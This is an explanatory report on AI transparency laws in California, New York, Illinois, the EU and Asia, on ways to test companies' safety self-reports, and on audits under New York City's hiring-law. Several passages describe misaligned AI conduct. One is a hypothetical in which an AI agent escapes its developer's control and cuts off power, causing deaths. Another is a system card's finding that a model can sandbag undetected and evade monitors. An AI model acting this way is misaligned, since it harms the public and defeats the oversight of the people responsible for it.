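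One weakness is the word "substantially". The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a change to a model is large enough to need a new report, so the developer largely determines when it must report again.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Members of the public can report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

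New York and Illinois have copied most of California's requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same definitions, covers the same ten topics and requires nearly the same transparency report. The main difference in the framework is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording but requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Illinois act is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit.

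Both newer laws help outsiders tell which companies they cover. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have filed. A company on the list has accepted that the law applies to it. If a company is missing, outsiders know that it hasn't filed, but they may still be unable to show that it should have.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their best models in all three states. This is probably true of the public documents, since a developer can write and post one framework and one transparency report that meet the strictest wording, and readers can then compare companies under the same ten headings. The common template does less to harmonise reports to governments, which go to three different agencies on different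 schedules. It also repeats California's gaps in the other two states, as all three keep incident reports confidential and none sets a minimum level of detail for a risk summary.

Federal law could still override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't itself cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* described federal action on AI regulation as absent. In November, *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, still treated the California law as in force and the federal questions as unresolved. As of December 2026, no federal statute appears to have displaced the three state laws. Anyone checking a particular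 duty should still look first for a recent injunction or act of Congress.

### Five other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the most heavily trained systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and any user can check whether they do.

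In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public generally have to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, so outsiders can confirm that a service is registered, but they don't see the test results. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires providers to classify their own systems by risk and notify the science ministry about those above the lowest level.

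Japan and the UK have relied mainly on cooperation. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and publishes some of its findings. Outsiders may learn a lot about a model this way, but they will seldom find a legal duty that the developer could have broken.

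### The duties side by side

The last column of the table shows what an outsider could judge from each duty's wording and from public documents.

| Duty | Who owes it | Published or regulator-only | Deadline | Can an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training-content summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Published | Since 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | Existence yes, completeness no |
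| EU: technical documentation | Same, with an open-source exemption | Authorities on request; a separate version for companies building on the model | Same | No |
| EU Code: model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office; public summary only if needed | Before the model reaches the market | No |
| EU: serious incident report | Providers of systemic-risk models | AI Office | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | No |
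| EU: entry in the high-risk register | Providers of listed systems; public authorities that use them | Mostly published | In practice from 2 December 2027 | Existence yes, grounds for an exemption no |
| EU: machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Providers of generative systems | Detectable in the output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Largely, with a suitable detector |
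| California: framework | Large frontier developers | Published, with redactions | Since 1 January 2026; changes within 30 days | Existence and topics yes, adherence no |
| California: transparency report | Frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Published, with redactions | By the release of the model | Basic facts yes, accuracy of summaries no |
| California: summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Regulator-only | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
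| California: critical incident report | Frontier developers | Regulator-only; yearly anonymised totals | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York: framework and transparency report | As in California | Published, with redactions | From 1 January 2027 | As in California, though "in detail" gives critics more to cite |
| New York: critical incident report | Frontier developers | Regulator-only; yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
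| Illinois: transparency report | As in California | Published, summaries machine-readable | From 1 January 2027, on the statute's wording | Format and basic facts yes, accuracy no |
| Illinois: framework | Large frontier developers | Published, with redactions | From 1 January 2028 | Existence and topics yes, adherence only through the audit |
| Illinois: critical incident report | Frontier developers | Regulator-only; anonymised totals by 2029 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
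| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | List of filers published | From 1 January 2027; renewed every 2 years in New York, yearly in Illinois | Filing yes, failure to file only if the company is known to qualify |
| South Korea: results of risk management | Developers of the most heavily trained systems | Regulator-only | Since 22 January 2026 | No |
| China: filing of generative AI services | Companies serving the public | List published, assessment regulator-only | Before launch | Registration yes, test results no |

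Most of the duties an outsider can judge concern whether a document exists, not whether it is true.

### The example claim under each law

Suppose the developer from the first section, which sells its model in the EU, California, Illinois and South Korea, is a large frontier developer and releases the model in December 2026. The developer says in its system card that it tested the model for dangerous capabilities as its framework requires.

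California's law gives the public the most information. The developer must publish its framework, so a reader can see whether it calls for such tests and what thresholds it sets. The transparency report must identify the model and summarise the assessments and their results. With these two documents, a checker can partly answer four of the six questions, those about the version, the tests, the results and the threshold. The law doesn't require the developer to publish the test dates or evidence that the model it tested is the one on sale.

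SB 53 also prohibits a large frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If the company ran no tests, the sentence probably violates this rule. A frontier developer with revenue below the threshold does not have to publish a framework or summarise its tests, but it too may not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

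In the EU, if the developer signed the Code, the AI Office should have a detailed model report from before the launch. European citizens are entitled to the training summary, which doesn't help check this claim, and perhaps to a short summary of the model report. South Korea's ministry may hold the results of the company's risk management, but Korean users can't see them. Illinois adds no requirements for a release in December 2026, but it would require a transparency report for a release a month later. That report has to refer to a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028, so the developer would presumably use its California framework.

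The developer doesn't sell the model in New York, but from January the state's law would apply if the developer trained or ran the model there. In China, the list of filed services would show that a model had been through the official process, but not how it performed. In the UK, the AI Security Institute might have tested the model and might publish something about it.

A citizen in Brussels or Seoul would therefore learn most about the claim from a document that the developer published to comply with California law. She can read it on the company's website, but she cannot vote in California, which decides what it must contain.

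### What the public would learn about a serious incident

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent running on this model escapes its developer's control, breaks into the systems of a company that supplies electricity in Illinois and Spain, and cuts the power for several hours. Two people who depend on electric breathing machines die. The developer learns the facts on a Monday morning. The model also operates in California and New York, so all three state laws apply.

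If the incident still puts lives in imminent danger, all three laws give the developer until Tuesday morning to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The developer must also report to New York's Department of Financial Services and to the Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General by Thursday morning, 72 hours after it had enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery.

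The EU deadline depends on how one classifies the event. ALLAI says the Code's two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but BCLP, a law firm, says the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". If the power came back the same day, the developer could argue that the limit didn't apply. It might then have five days, the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for incidents involving high-risk systems. The latter duty will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

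None of these reports would be public. California would include the incident, anonymised and aggregated with others, in a summary report due in January 2028. New York's first summary report is due at about the same time, and Illinois's by January 2029. The agencies must send these summary reports to lawmakers and the governor, but the statutes don't expressly require them to post the reports online. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company was involved, but the agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. For the first few months, the public would depend for information on the electricity company, the press, the victims' families and whatever the developer chose to say.

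In South Korea, the developer's risk management would have to cover incidents like this one, but the results go to the ministry. If the same thing happened in Japan or the UK, the electricity company would be more likely than the model's developer to have to report it to the authorities, under general rules on infrastructure.

Now suppose that nobody was hurt. In the three states, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The American agencies might therefore never hear about a blackout that harmed no one and cost $20 million, while the AI Office might hear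 about it within five days. The yearly totals would also omit it, so a low number in California's report could mean either that few things went wrong or that few of them met the definition.

### "Trust but verify"

The case for California's approach in *Trust but Verify* starts from lawmakers' uncertainty. If they regulate too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies choose their own precautions, subject to government checks, because they have much of the technical expertise, and they can add new tests to their frameworks without a new statute. *Trust but Verify* does not consider SB 53 sufficient, and it says much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The report discloses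 that one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, and it has already produced public documents that companies could previously withhold or abandon. But the statute is much more specific about trusting companies than about verifying what they do. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but doesn't require any agency to test a model, inspect a developer's records or compare a framework with what the company's staff did. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency, which seems a fairer description than "verify".

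A second objection is that SB 53 doesn't require the state to publish a finding about any named company, however thoroughly it checks. Elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters, but voters can hardly judge how well an office checks developers if all they see is an anonymised total once a year.

Some of this could change without a new law. New York's statute lets the responsible office consider further publication requirements, and gives information about the aftermath of critical safety incidents as an example. If the office required this, people could learn which developer's model had caused a blackout, and how the company responded, without relying on a leaked report.

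## Reading what companies report about themselves

No agency is required to compare a developer's safety framework with its report on a new model, but outsiders can. They can see which promises the company has backed with specific details, and sometimes they find a contradiction.

### How to test a self-report

1. Save a dated copy of the framework and of the system card. If the company has changed its framework, use the version in force on the day it released the model.
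2. Split the framework into single commitments. One sentence often contains several.
3. Mark each commitment as determinate or vague. A determinate commitment is clear enough that two readers would agree on what would break it, usually because it names an action and a date, number or condition.
4. Look for the matching passage in the system card. Note which version of the model it describes, who ran the tests and when.
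5. Label the commitment. "Supported" means that the company gives a specific account that fits the commitment. "Contradicted" means that a public document conflicts with it. "Impossible to check" means that the public documents don't settle the matter.

A supported commitment still rests on the company's word.

Dated copies matter because these documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the fifth version that year. Anthropic keeps earlier versions online, with marked-up comparisons for some, but the policy commits the company only to keeping the current version on its website. Anthropic also first revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Most of the corrections were minor, but some figures had named the wrong model.

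A company may also have more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California and EU rules, while describing its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise covers the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its policy. A company may therefore break a promise in its better-known framework without breaking the law. Anyone making a legal claim should start with the document the company published to comply with the law.

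Anthropic's policy illustrates the third step. Its promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is determinate. Its promise to "aim to minimize redactions" is vague, but it also promises to disclose the existence of each redaction, which is determinate. Outsiders can't check every determinate commitment. For example, Anthropic says it will share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but nobody outside the company can count them. Other passages only set goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic does not treat the targets in its safety roadmap as hard commitments. A reader should list such goals separately, since missing one isn't a breach.

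### An example: OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

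The framework is version 2, dated April 2025. In an account published before the release, OpenAI restated the Critical threshold in nearly the same words, so this version was probably still in force. The table compares six of the framework's commitments with that account and with the card's safety overview and section on internal deployment. A full review would also cover the rest of the card and could change some of the labels.

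| Commitment | Wording | What OpenAI reports | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Determinate | It tested Astra before release and rated it Critical for cybersecurity | Supported |
| Have safeguards while developing a Critical model, whatever the release plans | Determinate | Encrypted copies of the model, tighter access, monitoring, and alignment tests before internal use | Supported |
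| Share summaries of findings on emerging risks where feasible | Vague | Astra can underperform on purpose without detection, and can sometimes evade monitors, when told to | Supported |
| Deploy only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Vague | Stronger protections, with test results | Impossible to check |
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Determinate | It paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards | Impossible to check |
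| Make the case for the safeguards robust to a model's ability to undermine them | Vague | Several layers of protection, including monitors that Astra can sometimes evade | Impossible to check |

Three commitments are supported, none are contradicted and three are impossible to check. Another reader could reasonably count them differently, mainly because of the commitment to halt development.

According to the card, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after the attack involving its agents and Hugging Face. Soon afterwards it determined that Astra might reach Critical, strengthened its safeguards again and paused any work that didn't comply with them. One could conclude that OpenAI set a Critical standard as soon as it suspected it would need one, or object that the framework calls for a halt to development and OpenAI halted only some of it. The section on internal deployment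 doesn't include the information needed to settle this, which is when OpenAI specified the Critical standard and what training was under way at the time. "Impossible to check" seems the fairest label, but "contradicted" would not be absurd.

The card reports plenty of test results, but the framework doesn't say what results would meet the commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risk. In one internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%. If attacks succeeded independently at the remaining 0.21% rate, someone who tried a thousand times would succeed about twice. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a successful attack could do. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the whole framework, arguing that it isn't much of a commitment because the safeguard sections don't state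 a level of assurance.

Including the last commitment in the table is also a judgment call, and some readers would leave it out because the framework lists it under the heading "Potential response". OpenAI says it relies mainly on alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, and that monitoring is an extra layer of protection. The monitors' weakness therefore doesn't show that the whole case for the safeguards fails, but it makes that case harder to accept without seeing it.

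Some supported labels are more credible than others. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate when it rated Astra Critical, because that rating brings burdensome duties. A company that reports a model as below a threshold avoids such duties, so it has an incentive to understate.

These six commitments are not a random sample, so the count doesn't measure OpenAI's overall compliance. If all six had been about internal meetings, outsiders could probably have checked fewer of them. Anyone who publishes an exercise like this should include the commitments and the matching passages so that others can dispute the choices.

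### How self-reports fail

Vague wording is the most common difficulty in the example, but a commitment can also be hard to break because it gives the company an alternative to doing what it describes. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy changes. If it drops a safeguard and discloses this in the next report, it has kept the promise. The public still learns about the change, though perhaps months later.

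Companies also change their thresholds after publishing them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Its April 2025 framework could allow it to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Smaller edits can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and a reader who compared only the main headings would have missed it.

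A company can have good reasons for changing a commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Its current policy therefore makes some commitments depend on what its competitors do. This may be sensible, but it makes the commitments harder to check, because outsiders need to know how several companies are behaving to work out what one has promised. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition applies.

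Companies sometimes publish reports or run tests late. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed a few cases where it had not fully followed its own policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering either lapse on their own, which is a point in favour of candid self-reports. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. Under the longer interval, the same delay would not have been a breach.

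Finally, a card may name a test without giving the questions, the number of attempts or the tools the model could use. Readers also need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions hold more generally.

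### What the indices have found

Several groups have scored companies' disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data, its tests and how people use its model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team gathered information on the other six. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

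Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. The EU's requirement that companies publish a summary of their training data had applied to new models for only a few months by then. Most companies disclosed evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

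The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 used many new indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average also fell because some companies withdrew information they had once published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

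The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tries to judge safety more directly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

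Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

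That voluntary system grew out of promises that leading developers made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and EU compliance deadlines approached. The pledge led to these frameworks, but the approaching laws may have contributed as much. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul pledge under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework.

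Another voluntary scheme, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, invites companies to submit reports on their safety and governance practices. The OECD brought these reports together in a September 2025 study, which the institute describes as one of the first comparative views of how companies manage risk. Comparing the answers makes it easier to see which companies avoid a question, but it doesn't show whether the answers are true. The *AI Safety Index* includes an indicator for whether a company submitted a report.

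### Why indices measure disclosure better than conduct

A researcher can check online whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but she needs to talk to employees to find out whether they can safely use it. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well in the index, for example, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

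Cases like this enter an index when a journalist or whistleblower has uncovered them. Otherwise the scorers have to rely on what companies publish. The institute admits that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company that does little from one that does a lot but reports little. Security for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, is important, but the institute couldn't grade spending on it because companies rarely disclose how much they spend.

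The two indices therefore rate the same companies quite differently. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the same middle group for transparency. On a scale that runs up to 4.3, the safety index gave Anthropic 2.66 and DeepSeek 0.47. The indices used different evidence from different dates, so neither result refutes the other. IBM scored 95 for transparency by answering nearly all of the questions well, but that doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

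Scores also reflect how much effort a company puts into the index. Wan and colleagues found that companies did considerably better when they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the team. This could mean that open companies are more willing to take part, or that taking part raises the score. The safety index counts answering the institute's survey as an indicator. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A company could reject that policy position and still report its risks honestly.

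The evidence sheets behind the overall grade are more useful than the grade itself for checking a particular duty, because they gather a company's statements on one topic in one place. The grade is better for seeing broad changes, such as several companies weakening the same kind of promise.

### Whether language models can judge compliance documents

Checking every developer's commitments by hand would take a long time, but language models could do some of the reading. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge whether a document describes a system that complies with the EU's AI Act.

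Little real technical documentation is public, so the researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. The systems had eight uses, including credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each excerpt, the model first outlined the system, then planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act, and finally wrote the documentation. The articles covered risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Six people with legal training scored the excerpts' probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people reviewing each excerpt. Ten language models then did the same task.

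Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts' median scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624. It scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. For a watchdog, scoring too high is worse than scoring too low because it means missing breaches. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less generous but made its scores less accurate in other ways.

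The experts often disagreed. For one credit-scoring system, two gave the highest possible score for compliance and the third gave the lowest. No court had yet interpreted the relevant articles, and the detailed technical standards were unfinished. A model that matches the experts' median score therefore matches a reasonable opinion about the law, which courts may later reject.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The main limitation would remain, because the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a breach that the document describes, and a company that hides a breach won't describe it. Real assessments may also involve source code and conversations with staff. Once companies know that a model will assess their documents, they can write them to get a favourable result. The benchmark doesn't cover the EU's rules for general-purpose models or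 the American state laws, so its results give little direct evidence of how well a model would compare a framework with a system card.

For now, it makes sense to have a model list the commitments and find possible matches, and have a person check each passage and choose the label. Wan and colleagues used a similar method. They found that AI agents were good at locating information about companies, but they still reviewed each item by hand.

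### The case for self-reporting

Self-reports draw on what a developer's staff already know, such as how they built a model and which tests gave them trouble. An outsider might need months to learn as much. Self-reports are also fast. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day it released the model, and within three weeks it had added limitations to the alignment section and corrected faulty health results. A regulator would have struggled to produce a comparable document by then.

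Companies also sometimes publish information that counts against them. The Astra card says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These admissions are more credible than reassurances because a company has little to gain from inventing them, but they don't show that it has disclosed everything.

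Anyone can also read public self-reports, while a growing share of other disclosures is private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately. Journalists and researchers can at least test the claims in a public document, even a flawed one.

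The law can make self-reports more reliable by punishing false ones, as California's does for some statements about risk and compliance. A company that might have to defend a statement in court has a reason to check it first. But the same threat may encourage lawyers to remove specific claims, because a vague one like "our safeguards are robust" is much harder to prove false than "we ran 400 trials before release." Penalties for false statements would therefore work better if companies also had to provide a minimum level of detail.

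## Gathering evidence without the company's help

Outsiders can also gather evidence themselves by testing a company's products, reading the notices the law requires it to post, asking public bodies for documents and listening to employees who come forward. Most of these methods work better on deployers than on frontier developers, because deployers are numerous and some of what they do is visible to the people it affects. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing what a frontier developer does before it releases a model.

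### Testing a released model

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and someone who can program can send it thousands of questions automatically. A tester who gets the model to write working code for breaking into a bank's computers has disproved any claim that its safeguards always prevent this, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the claim, because a more skilled tester might still succeed.

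Tests like this are useful for checking rules about how a product behaves. For example, the EU requires generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so a tester with a suitable detector can create images and look for the mark. Tests can't show what a developer did before release, though finding a dangerous ability in a model is a reason to doubt the developer's own tests or safeguards.

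A tester may not know which model she is testing. A developer can change the model behind a public interface, or the filters around it, without telling anyone, so a result from March may not hold in May. Testers can reduce this problem by saving the full answers with the date, settings and version label, and by repeating the test later. Downloadable models are easier to test reliably because the files stay the same and two testers can confirm that they have identical copies. Testers cannot learn anything from a public interface about models that a company uses only internally.

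Terms of service can also be an obstacle, because they often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can close the account of someone who tries. In the United States, breaking such terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers would not violate the federal computer crime law by creating fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even if the sites' terms prohibited it. The ruling did not require the sites to allow the research.

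### Records held by public bodies and platforms

When the deployer is a public body, outsiders may be able to look up its AI tools in a register, but the register will be incomplete if agencies don't report every tool. New York City publishes a yearly account of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and City & State (2026) reported the State Comptroller's concern that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. An agency that lists no tools may have none or may not have reported them.

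A freedom-of-information request can help tell these cases apart. Someone who suspects that an immigration office sorts applications with a model can ask for its contracts, risk assessments and correspondence with the supplier. Such requests can reveal information about a private developer only from documents that a public body holds, and exemptions can be broad. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, asked for records showing who had influenced California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A legislative committee supplied letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communication with the bill's sponsor under an exemption it could have chosen not to use.

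Incident databases gather reports of harm from many places. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on press coverage, while the OECD's monitor scans the news automatically. An entry can show that someone credibly reported a harm and roughly what happened, but it rarely establishes that anyone broke a rule. The number of entries also depends on what journalists notice, so a rising total may reflect more harm or more coverage.

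The databases could still help check official figures. Suppose one lists three deaths after losses of control that clearly meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, but the state's anonymised total for the same period is two. Either a developer failed to report or the state counted differently, and a legislator could ask which. Members of the public can also report incidents themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois must set up a way for both the public and developers to do this, as California has done.

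In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to a company's internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can apply for data to study the systemic risks these services create, such as those to elections or children, and whether the company's precautions work. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides on the application. The company can ask for changes if disclosure would expose trade secrets.

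Article 40 gives outsiders stronger access than the frontier AI laws do, because the company doesn't choose who studies it. But it covers an AI developer only if the developer runs a designated service, and the research has to concern that service's risks. It doesn't create a general right to see how a developer tested a new model.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

The best real-world test of public postings is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and candidates for promotion. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it.

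New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its implementing rules forbid an employer to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employment section of the employer's website must show the date of the audit, a summary of the results and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary must explain where the data came from and give figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two.

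The main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52%, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

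Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They can do this on their website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 therefore complies with the law, but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

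### What the student investigators found

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as job seekers would, but without submitting applications. The research team had compiled a list of 511 employers, mainly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and drew 391 at random. A student spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask about missed documents, which turned up two more audits.

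| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. Even trained students had trouble finding the documents. Fewer than a third of those they thought might be audits were, because companies' sites also contained diversity reports, privacy notices and financial audits.

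The study couldn't show that any particular employer among the silent 95% or so had broken the law. Some explanations for the silence are innocent. The employer may not use such a tool, or it may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the law doesn't cover the one it has. It may send its notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they hadn't applied. Other explanations would probably involve a breach. The employer may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor while it uses the tool, or may be hiding an audit. The students may also have missed a document in an obscure part of the site. The study uses the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders can't tell whether missing evidence indicates a breach.

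Much of the problem comes from how the city's rules define a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one would have to post an audit, depending on how their recruiters weigh the score, which a job seeker can't see. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

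A law could avoid most of this ambiguity by requiring every employer to post either an audit or a statement that it doesn't use a covered tool. An employer that posted neither would then be in breach. The statement would still be a self-report, but a false statement would be easier to act on than no statement at all.

The audits that employers did post may not be typical. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, which could mean that the tools were mostly fair. But *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors told Groves and colleagues that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. The auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.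 If companies with bad results tend not to publish them, the published ratios will look good even if many tools perform badly.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the postings, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

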